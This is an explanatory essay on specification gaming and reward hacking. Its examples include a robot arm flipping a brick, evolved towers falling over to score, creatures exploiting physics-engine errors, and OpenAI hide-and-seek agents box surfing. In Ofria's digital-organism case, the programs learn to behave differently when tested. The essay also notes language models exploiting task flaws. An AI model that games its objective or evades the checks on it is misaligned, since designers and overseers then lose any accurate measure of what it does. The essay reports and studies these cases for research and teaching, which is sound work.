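# Why trained AI systems fail comically at unfamiliar tasks

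## How a learner can succeed at its objective and fail at the task

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their rules. A designer chooses a score, and a training procedure repeatedly changes the program, keeping the changes that improve the score. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players of Go, chess and poker, but it has also produced many absurd results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 surprises, some brilliant and some ridiculous. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 more, mostly from newer kinds of system. In many of the ridiculous cases, training raised the score without producing what the designer wanted.

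### Learning from a score

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates, such as a hundred control programs for a walking robot. A fitness function scores each candidate, for instance by the distance the robot covers before it falls. The algorithm copies the highest-scoring candidates, makes random changes to the copies, scores them again, and repeats this for many generations. Lehman and colleagues compare the process to horse breeding. The comparison is good up to a point, but a breeder who selects for speed also looks at the horse, while the algorithm uses only the score.

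In reinforcement learning, the learner learns by trial and error. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a reward function assigns a number to what it does. Training makes actions followed by more reward more likely, which increases the total reward over time. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a household robot gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug.

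In supervised learning, a program learns from data without taking actions. The designer supplies many inputs paired with the right answers, such as labeled photographs. The program produces an answer, a formula measures how far it is from the right one, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. Today's large language models are first trained this way on vast amounts of internet text, then learn skills such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning.

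In all three cases, the procedure uses only its inputs and a score, not the designer's reasons for choosing that score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that engineers log the real measure of the task separately from the reward, because a policy optimises the implemented reward regardless of what the designer intended.

The *objective* is the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as fitness, reward or error. The *success criterion* is the rule or measurement used to judge whether a result is good, and designers often build the objective from it. The *intended task* is what the designer wanted done, including everything they left unsaid. To take another example from Dharna and colleagues, suppose the intended task is a clean house with everything where it belongs, and the objective is to minimise visible clutter. A robot can do very well on that objective by pushing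 things under tables and into the wrong cupboards.

Nobody would have to warn a human cleaner against this, because the cleaner has *background knowledge*, which is what people know about the world and one another's purposes without being told. People also bring it to games and experiments, where they respect limits that no rule states, whereas a program is bound only by the limits somebody has implemented. A learner's *training distribution* is the range of situations it trained in and how often each occurred. A situation is *out of distribution* if it occurred rarely or never in training.

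### Three routes to an absurd result

Like the robot with the clutter under the table, a learner can fail by earning a high score in a way its designer did not intend. More training, if anything, makes this worse, because the objective favours the behaviour.

A learner can also get stuck at a mediocre score. Most training proceeds by small changes, so the learner can settle in a *local optimum*, a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different one would score much higher. A simulated robot that runs on its back may be stuck this way. The objective may be sensible in such a case, but the learner does poorly at it.

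In the remaining case, a learner develops a habit that earns its score fairly during training, then applies it in a new situation where it makes no sense. Dharna and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to drive in mountains and may then perform arbitrarily badly on flat ground. Sometimes the learner keeps its skill in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

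The misplaced habit and the unintended high score can be hard to tell apart on video, but they need different fixes. Training on a wider range of situations is a natural way to address the habit. It does little about the unintended high score, because a learner can find a solution the designer didn't foresee even in situations it has met thousands of times in training.

### The arm that turned the brick over

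*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a small, well-documented case. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or seven and a half seconds.

The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never end in a stack and training had no success to reinforce. The team therefore rewarded partial progress. In the published version, the arm receives 0.125 per step when its fingers have reached the first brick, 0.25 when it has grasped the brick, and 1 when the stack is finished.

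Rewarding a grasp requires a way to detect one, and the team used height. A brick at least 3 centimetres above the table counted as grasped, since that "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But the measured height depends on which point of the brick is used. While the team was still designing the reward, one version used the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over.

*Specification gaming*, a later DeepMind article (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), explains why flipping the brick earned reward. According to the article, the reward was for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. When the brick sits normally, that face lies on the table at height zero. When the brick is upside down, the face is a full brick's height above the table and stays there with no further effort. The original paper describes a faulty grasping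 reward, while the later article mentions only a reward for height, but both attribute the flip to which part of the brick the reward measured.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the flip to the specification, and they name the conditions it lacked. The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned. The situation was not out of distribution either, because the flip emerged during training, where every attempt began with the arm in a random configuration. Adding the missing conditions one at a time shows how much the word "stack" implies.

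The original criterion requires the red brick's bottom face to be high and the arm not to be touching the brick, so a flipped brick passes. Also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face rules out a flipped brick and one lying on its side. However, a red brick resting crookedly across the edge of the blue one still passes, and so, briefly, does one that the arm has tossed into the air the right way up. Adding a requirement that the red brick's bottom face line up with the blue brick's top face rules out the crooked brick and any brick thrown off to the side.

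Popov and colleagues published a test for a finished stack that is stricter about position. The centre of the red brick must lie inside a small box around the place it would occupy if properly stacked, which excludes a brick that is aligned but too high. The team measured the box along the blue brick's own axes, so the test still works if the arm knocks that brick askew. But the formula includes only the position of the red brick's centre, not which way up the brick lies or whether the fingers have let go. These gaps evidently did little harm, since the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

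The same experiments also produced a local optimum. At one stage the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because opening the hand ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The objective still strongly favoured stacking. With the published values, an arm that held a brick for the whole attempt would collect at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, while policies that stacked reliably collected more than 100.

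The team found two fixes. The first added a reward that rises smoothly as the held brick approaches the blue one. The second started attempts partway through the task, from states reached by a controller that had already learned it. With those starting points, the plain reward of 1 for a finished stack was enough, and the arm learned within a million steps. The second fix seems better because it removes the grasping reward, and with it the risk of getting that reward wrong, but it needs a controller or a human demonstrator that can already do the task.

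### Specification gaming and move 37

Krakovna and colleagues call behaviour like the flip *specification gaming*, which they define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. Many researchers call the same thing *reward hacking*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, the one the designer cares about.

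Dharna and colleagues divide the cases into two kinds. In some, the reward is flawed, as with the brick. In others, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the learner bypass the challenge. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment jointly specify the task. The term has also broadened over time. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies it to language models that exploit flaws in a task after training is over, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) traces the progression from simple tricks with simple metrics to deliberate cheating.

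The same inventiveness also produced one of the most admired moves in the history of Go, which is a reason not to make learners less inventive. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a holder of 18 world titles, in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver of DeepMind, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, recalls that players learn from an early age to make that move only on the third or fourth line. Commentators thought AlphaGo had made a mistake. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

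Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, explained the move by saying that the program's decisions were "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", as quoted by Google Arts & Culture. That is a little too strong, because AlphaGo first learned from the games of human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But the self-play rewarded winning regardless of convention, so a move that human tradition excluded could survive if it won. The flipped brick survived for much the same reason, because the score did not account for the human habit that would have excluded it.

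We can tell move 37 from the flipped brick by looking at the intended task, but not by oddness or score. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. The score was high for both move 37 and the flipped brick. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and write that they have no objective way to tell one kind from the other. This seems right for anyone who has only the behaviour and the score. The intended task in Go was to win, and the rules determine who wins, so any legal way of winning was acceptable to DeepMind. Stacking bricks had no comparable rules. If DeepMind had wanted a program to demonstrate orthodox play to beginners, move 37 would have been the blunder that the commentators took it for.

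Better learning algorithms can make this problem worse, because a strong learner is more likely than a weak one to find a loophole in its objective. A weak learner may miss the loophole and end up near the intended behaviour by default. Krakovna and colleagues therefore expect correct specification to matter more as learning algorithms improve.

### Why the mistake looks obvious afterwards

Once someone has explained the flip, it is hard to see how a team of specialists could have missed it. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this reaction, which psychologists call hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Many of these researchers ran the experiments that surprised them, so they have an interest in making this argument, but there are good reasons to accept it.

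Checking a behaviour is much easier than thinking of it. A reader who knows the result can compare the flipped brick with the criterion in a few seconds, but the designer would have had to think of every behaviour that meets the criterion beforehand. Background knowledge keeps most of them from coming to mind. Someone who imagines lifting a brick imagines it the right way up. Lehman and colleagues find the same problem among experts in physics, optics and geology, whose fitness functions failed to penalise solutions that seemed too ridiculous for the experts to think of. Reading the program carefully may not help either, because many programs have outcomes that nobody can predict without running them, as computer scientists have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

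Experience helps somewhat. According to Dharna and colleagues, most seasoned developers have learned to assume that most reward functions contain a loophole. Identifying the particular loophole is harder, and Lehman and colleagues report that even veterans get comical results from their first attempts in a new simulation.

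## Evolved creatures that fell over instead of walking

DeepMind's engineers chose the shape of the brick-stacking arm, so training could change only its behaviour. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, ran an evolutionary algorithm that could change the body too. He wanted creatures that moved across simulated ground, but his first attempts produced tall, stiff ones that got a high score by falling over.

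### Block bodies and small networks

Each creature had a body of rectangular blocks connected by joints and a small neural network that controlled it. Sensors measured the joint angles and detected contact with the ground. The network combined these signals using operations such as sums, comparisons and sine waves, and its outputs determined the forces at the joints. A single genetic description specified both body and network. It could reuse instructions, so one description of a leg might produce four legs, each with its own copy of the circuit that moved it. A mutation could lengthen a block, change the strength of a connection or add a new part.

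Sims typically kept a population of 300. Each creature spent about ten simulated seconds in a world with gravity and friction and received a score. The top fifth survived and produced offspring to fill the other 240 places, with higher scorers producing more. Some offspring were mutated copies of one parent, while others combined two parents. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

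For movement on land, the fitness function was average speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over when the trial began. Some then somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer.

### How much a fall is worth

Suppose the creature is a uniform rigid tower of height $L$, standing on its end. Its centre of mass is $L/2$ above the base. When the tower pivots at the base and lands flat, its centre of mass ends up near the ground, $L/2$ to one side. Over a trial of $T$ seconds, its average ground speed is therefore

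$$v = \frac{L}{2T}$$

A 10-metre tower that falls over moves its centre of mass 5 metres, which scores 0.5 metres per second in a ten-second trial. A 20-metre tower scores 1 metre per second, so doubling the height doubles the score without any joint having to move.

Under Earth's gravity, a 10-metre tower that starts one degree off vertical lands after about 4.3 seconds and then lies still, but its average speed over the ten-second trial is still calculated from the full distance. Taller towers fall more slowly, though any tower up to about 50 metres lands in time with the same lean. A somersault would score higher, because if the 10-metre tower carried on over its far end and landed flat again, its centre of mass would travel 15 metres, for a score of 1.5 metres per second. Its joints would have to help, because the first landing wastes energy.

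The same formula shows why average speed looked like a sensible measure. A person 1.8 metres tall who falls flat gains 0.9 metres, which is 0.09 metres per second over ten seconds, while an ordinary walking pace is about 1.4 metres per second. Falling therefore hardly affects the average speed of a body of fixed human size, but it matters a great deal once the algorithm can choose the height.

Height was also easy to evolve. A slightly taller tower falls slightly further, so each small mutation toward height improved a creature's score immediately, whereas walking needs limbs and a rhythm that work together before it improves the score much. Sims had also made the maximum force at a joint proportional to the cross-section of the parts it connected, while weight grew with volume, as it does in animals. A creature twice as large in every direction was therefore four times as strong but eight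 times as heavy, so larger creatures had more trouble lifting a leg but travelled further by falling.

A tower could score by falling because the measure counted any movement over the ground, whatever caused it. This required no fault in the simulated physics, since a real tower of the same shape would fall the same way and cover the same distance. Some of Sims's swimmers and jumpers exploited errors in the simulator, but correcting those errors would not have lowered a falling tower's score.

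### Letting the creatures settle first

Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began. He ran the simulation with no friction and no force at the joints until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. A tall creature lost its height during this period, so falling could no longer improve its result.

The same fitness function then produced real locomotion. Some creatures crawled on leg-like limbs, some pulled themselves along like inchworms, and others hopped. A surprising number of simple creatures shuffled along, or rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air. These counted as successes because Sims used "walking" to mean any way of moving on land.

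The drawback of this repair is that limp joints can't hold a creature upright, so one that could walk well if it started on its feet must first get up. This favours low bodies, and may partly explain why so many of the walkers shuffled.

Sims used a different safeguard for his swimmers. He gave more weight to their speed late in the trial, so that steady swimming scored higher than a single push at the start. On land, the same weighting would have lowered the score of the 10-metre tower, which stops moving before the halfway point, without making every other creature start the trial collapsed on the ground. It would have been less effective against a tower that fell slowly enough to still be moving at the end.

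In another 1994 experiment, Sims made pairs of creatures compete for control of a cube, and a tall creature could win by falling on it. To prevent this, he again let the bodies settle first and placed each creature behind a sloping plane, so taller ones had to start further from the cube. Some creatures still reached it by stretching out as they fell forward. This was a fair way to win, because the winner was whichever creature controlled the cube after eight seconds, however it got there.

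### Jumpers that did not jump

Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague later bred creatures in a different simulator to jump as high as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, his first experiments defined fitness as the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it also produced a tall, motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high without any jumping.

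If the weight of a 15-centimetre creature is evenly spread, its centre of gravity starts at 7.5 centimetres, and a 7-centimetre jump raises it to 14.5. Any evenly built tower taller than 29 centimetres has a higher centre of gravity than that while standing still.

Krčah then changed the measure to the height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure, because its bottom block stays where it is. The new experiments produced some extremely tall creatures whose scores were nearly ten times better. Somebody had to watch the creatures move to see that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung up. The heavy head released more than enough energy as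 it fell to lift the light pole.

The table compares three idealised creatures. The tower and the pole are 70 centimetres tall, ten times the height of the real jump. Sims had measured jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. The last column is close to that measure if "lowest" means whichever part is lowest at that moment.

| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that began lowest | Greatest gap under the whole body |
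|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 70 cm tower that stands still | 35 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head that flips over | nearly 70 cm | up to 70 cm | close to 0 cm |

The height of the centre of gravity is a good guide to jumping if all the bodies are about equally tall, and so is the height of the foot if the body stays upright. Both conditions are easy to overlook because they hold when people compare the standing jumps of human athletes.

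Measuring the gap under the whole body would have caught both tricks, but a tall creature with a light leg could still score well by whipping the leg up towards its head faster than it falls. This briefly leaves a large gap beneath the creature without raising its centre of gravity. A better measure might be how far the centre of gravity rises after the creature leaves the ground. If the simulated physics is sound, that depends only on how fast the centre of gravity is moving upwards at take-off, so standing still, flipping over and tucking up a leg all score little or nothing. A tall body that collapsed and bounced could still do well, so this measure would also need Sims's settling period.

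### How far repeated patching works

Sims eliminated his towers with one repair, while Krčah's repair led to a worse exploit than the one it removed. This is probably because Sims took away the stored energy that every version of the falling trick needed, whereas Krčah changed which point on the body counted, and a creature could still benefit from being tall.

Lehman and colleagues also describe work by Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, who studied self-copying computer programs that evolve. Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study another effect of mutation on its own. He tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while but then rose, because the test always presented the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those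 inputs appeared.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in each line of descent as the programs ran, instead of relying on a separate test, and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

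People can also run out of patience with patching. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the algorithm returned another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

Designers should therefore expect several rounds of this. Lehman and colleagues advise them to look for loopholes as an adversary would, and to watch simulated solutions regularly instead of trusting the scores. These checks seem enough for simulated creatures, where a failed run takes a few hours of computing and anyone can see that a pole has flipped over. They are much less reassuring where a failure is harmful or hard to see. Lehman and colleagues call for careful supervision when people use evolved systems in the real world.

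### Selecting for novelty or by eye

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search, a more radical approach that ignores the objective and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. They applied it to a simulated two-legged robot with a fixed body, and compared it with ordinary selection for distance walked in 15 seconds. To measure how different two walks were, they compared the positions of the robot's centre of mass at one-second intervals.

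Early controllers for such a robot nearly all fall over, and so do slight variations on them. A controller that steps rhythmically may also fall, and selection for distance then discards it. Novelty search can keep it because it falls in a new way. Over 50 runs of each method, controllers from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for those from selection for distance. The best controller from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from selection for distance walked 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended in a local optimum of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating gait.

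This is good evidence that novelty search can free a learner that is stuck, but weaker evidence that it would have helped Sims. A robot with a fixed body can fall in only so many places, so it soon has to do something other than fall to be novel. If bodies can grow, each taller tower lands somewhere new, and novelty search could keep producing taller towers. A falling tower could also still win if the experimenter chooses the final winner by average speed.

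In *Solving deceptive tasks in robot body-brain co-evolution by searching for behavioral novelty* (2010), Krčah applied novelty search to robots whose bodies and controllers evolve together. In his doctoral thesis, *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots* (2016), he reports that the method can prevent evolution from settling too early in a local optimum, but only for certain problems.

Novelty search also provides no incentive to refine a good solution once it finds one. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest using it to find promising candidates and then improving them with an ordinary objective, or rewarding novelty and fitness together. *RoboMoRe* (2025) asks for both by instructing a language model to propose robot bodies and reward functions that are quite different from all previous ones and also promote high fitness, measured as distance walked. It also adds rewards for spinning and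 bouncing to make robots roll or jump, so a tumbling gait of the kind Sims had to suppress can also be the intended behavior.

The remaining option is for a person to choose which creatures survive. A designer can reject a toppling tower on sight, even without having thought to exclude it beforehand. But a single run of 100 generations, with 240 new creatures in each, produces about 24,000 ten-second trials, which would take about 67 hours to watch. Sims thought that scoring every creature by eye would take too much patience. He suggested using the fitness function for most of the selection, looking only at the successful creatures from many separate runs, and starting new runs from the ones he liked.

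## Creatures and controllers that exploited errors in the physics simulation

Some of Sims's swimmers and jumpers moved in ways that no real body could, unlike his falling towers, which would have fallen just as well outside the computer. The software that calculated the creatures' motion made small errors, some of which added energy. A creature that triggered the energy-adding errors often enough got a high score.

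### How a physics engine calculates motion

A physics engine is software that calculates how simulated bodies move and collide. Real motion is continuous, but the engine calculates positions only at separate time steps, perhaps a hundredth of a second apart. At each step it adds up the forces on every body, such as gravity, friction and the pull of the joints. The total force determines the body's acceleration, which changes its velocity, which in turn changes its position.

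The simplest way to do this is the explicit Euler method, which holds velocity and acceleration at their starting values throughout each step. But the velocity of a body on a curved path is always changing. A simulated ball swinging in a circle, for example, moves in a straight line during one step and ends up slightly outside the circle. The next step starts from there, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

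Collisions cause a different error. The engine calculates nothing between steps, so a foot that is above the floor at one step may be below it at the next. The engine looks for overlapping bodies and pushes them apart, either with an impulse (an instant change of velocity) or with a temporary spring force that grows with the depth of the overlap. Sims used impulses for fast collisions and springs for slow ones.

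Suppose a 1-kilogram foot reaches the floor at 1 metre per second, and the engine takes steps of 0.01 seconds. The foot can sink up to 1 centimetre into the floor before the engine detects the overlap. A real floor would have resisted all the way down, but the simulated floor has not, so the foot still has the 0.5 joules of kinetic energy it arrived with. If the floor then pushes back like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a 1-centimetre overlap stores another 0.5 joules, doubling the foot's energy. With a step twice as long, the overlap could be 2 centimetres deep and store 2 joules.

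### Free energy from twitching

The Euler method can add energy even when nothing collides. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with displacement $x$ and velocity $v$. Its angular frequency $\omega$ measures how fast it oscillates, and its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$. If each step lasts $h$ seconds, the Euler method gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - h\omega^2 x$$

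For a weight of one unit of mass, the energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which stays constant for a real spring of this kind. Substituting the new values gives

$$E_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v - h\omega^2 x)^2 + \omega^2 (x + hv)^2\right] = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E$$

The terms containing $xv$ cancel and the leftover terms are both positive, so the energy grows at every step, wherever the weight is.

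A spring with $\omega = 10$ per second swings about 1.6 times a second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, its energy grows by 1% each step, which compounds to about 2.7-fold over the 100 steps in a second. A spring with $\omega = 1$ per second gains only about 1% a second. Over a ten-second trial like those Sims used, the slower spring gains about 10%, while the faster one ends up with roughly 21,000 times its initial energy.

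According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some swimmers then evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very fast, which propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring is a simplified model of a twitching part, but it helps explain why the parts were small and moved fast. A joint's strength depended on cross-section, so a block with half the length, width and height gets a quarter of the turning force. Its resistance to turning is only one thirty-second as large, so it can change its speed of rotation eight times as quickly.

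Drag from the water makes fast movement even more important. If drag slows the weight with an acceleration of $-\gamma v$, the energy changes, on average, by a factor of $1 - \gamma h + \omega^2 h^2$ per step, so the weight gains energy overall only if $\omega^2 h > \gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and the same step of 0.01 seconds, the break-even point is $\omega = 10$. At half that frequency, the weight loses about half its energy every second, much as a real one would, so a designer who tested the simulator with ordinary paddling would have seen nothing wrong. At twice the break-even frequency, its energy grows 19-fold every second.

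Sims's published system uses a more accurate method, which estimates its error at each step and adjusts the step length accordingly. For the spring with $\omega = 10$ and steps of 0.01 seconds, such a method changes the energy by less than one part in ten million per step. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to move the weight. The spring's energy then fluctuates around the right value instead of growing, as long as $\omega h$ is less than 2.

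### Bodies that hit themselves or sank into the floor

Sims's jumpers exploited an error in how the physics engine handled collisions. If two parts of a creature touched corner to corner in a certain way, the engine threw the creature into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". Other creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them.

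Neither trick could work in reality, because the forces between two parts of one body are equal and opposite. They can change the body's shape, but to move its centre of mass the body has to push against something else, such as the ground. The fitness function measured height or speed and didn't check what the creature had pushed against. Sims had no reason to add that check if he trusted the physics engine to keep these forces equal and opposite.

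Nick Cheney and colleagues later bred soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step to each robot, using shorter steps for robots with more cells because it estimated that they were less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long step. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected it, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. This free energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

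Adjusting the time step to the number of cells was a reasonable way to save computing when that number depended only on what made a good walker. But once evolution could change the number, each robot's body also determined how accurately the simulator tested it. Cheney's team increased the damping where a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The new time step seems a better repair than the minimum size because it reduces the overlap that produced the energy, while the minimum size only rules out the particular bodies that caused trouble.

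### An aircraft brake, climbable walls and carbon atoms

A simulation can also fail because a number becomes too large for the computer to store. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but gently. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

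The controllers were creating a force so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes returned zero, much as an old mileage counter returns to zero after its highest number. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the controllers earned a perfect score.

Stopping a 15-tonne aircraft from 60 metres per second in 3 seconds takes an average force of 300,000 newtons, whatever the control software does. A rule that rejected any stop with much less force would have excluded the false solutions, even if nobody knew about the overflow. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, then looked for one in the simulator. He later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

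NERO is a 2005 video game in which robots evolve while people play. During its development, players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to go around.

William Punch's carbon atoms ended up on top of one another because of a flaw in an energy model rather than a physics engine. The physicists had tested the model well and wanted to find a new structure resembling a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. They asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. Both questions were fair, since a formula can be accurate for every arrangement a physicist would think of trying and still give nonsense when two atoms are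 zero distance apart. The physicists already knew that atoms can't share a position, so they didn't need the formula to rule it out.

### Hide-and-seek

The most elaborate case comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), in which OpenAI researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. They wanted to find out whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. They built the game in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research.

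One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object so that the other team couldn't move it. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider gained 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area, so agents got no points for touching a box or a ramp.

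The agents were trained with reinforcement learning against opponents that were improving at the same rate, so each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. The first five entries below come from Baker and colleagues, and the last count from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
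| From the start | Both | Running away and chasing |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Building forts from boxes and walls |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Using ramps to get over the walls of the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Moving the ramps to the edge and locking them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Riding on boxes to the forts |
| About 458 million | Hiders | Locking every box before building the fort |

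The seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the hiders' fort. The researchers called this box surfing. They had expected no new strategies after the ramps were locked, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left.

A person who stands on a box can't drag it along by pulling on it, because their feet push it backwards as hard as their hands pull it forwards. OpenAI's agents had no feet and moved by applying a force directly to themselves, which worked whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that grabbed the box beneath it therefore carried the box along. The error was in the design of the agents, which let them move without pushing against anything. Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, but MuJoCo calculated the motion correctly for the forces it received.

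The agents exploited the engine itself in other ways. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the arena at a particular angle, so that the ramps went through the wall and seekers couldn't use them. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list, also reports that seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle.

In early versions the arena had no outer boundary, and hiders learned to pick up something to hide behind and run away with it forever. This was one of the oddest strategies, and it needed no error in the physics. It earned the hiders full reward because the seekers never saw them. The team added outer walls and the penalty for leaving. In a simpler version of the game, both teams also lost points for taking an object out of the arena, which would remove the benefit of pushing a ramp through the wall.

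The team left box surfing in the published game, so the hiders had to counter it. Locking every box only partly worked, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. A designer could have stopped surfing completely by letting agents propel themselves only while touching the floor. That would also have removed the last two of the six strategies, since hiders lock the spare boxes only because seekers can ride them.

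Whether surfing was a failure depends on what the researchers wanted. It succeeded as a way of finding hiders, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team found it exciting. But the paper lists it among the unwanted behaviors that future environments should avoid. This seems right given the paper's larger claim that competition can produce skills relevant to the physical world. Unlike using a ramp to climb into a fort, which would also work in a playground, surfing works only in OpenAI's arena.

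### What the trained agents could do elsewhere

Baker and colleagues also gave the trained agents five other tasks, with some further training on each. They compared these agents with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had trained by seeking unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the novelty-seeking agents and the agents trained from scratch at locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at remembering how many boxes had moved out of sight to each side. They eventually did as well as the agents trained from scratch at building a shelter around a cylinder, but took slightly longer to learn.

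The shelter result is surprising because these agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. OpenAI concluded that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but couldn't use this skill elsewhere without a lot more training. The researchers suspect the skills are entangled with the rest of what the network learned. A person who had just built a fort to hide in would see at once that building a shelter around a cylinder is much the same task.

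Small changes to the original game hurt performance much less. Hiders trained in teams of up to three still did fairly well in teams of four to six, and extra ramps lowered their score only gradually.

The team also tried a game in which the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from the seekers. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation period, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking the other two hiders' way out.

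The hiders exploited a gap in the rules rather than an error in the physics. The rules said that seekers could not move themselves during preparation, but not that hiders couldn't move them. Children playing the game would regard this as cheating, or at least as missing the point, because the preparation period is supposed to give one side time to hide. The researchers varied a penalty that discouraged hiders from going near the walls. When it applied throughout the game, the hiders still learned to push the seekers into the corner, using a long box so they could stay near the middle, but this took about twice as much training.

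### The objection that the real world has no simulator bugs

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases are relevant to real-world machines, even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a false assumption in the specification of the task. In their example, the designers of a system that manages traffic might assume, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the software running the roads has no bugs or security holes. A capable enough system could find one and use it.

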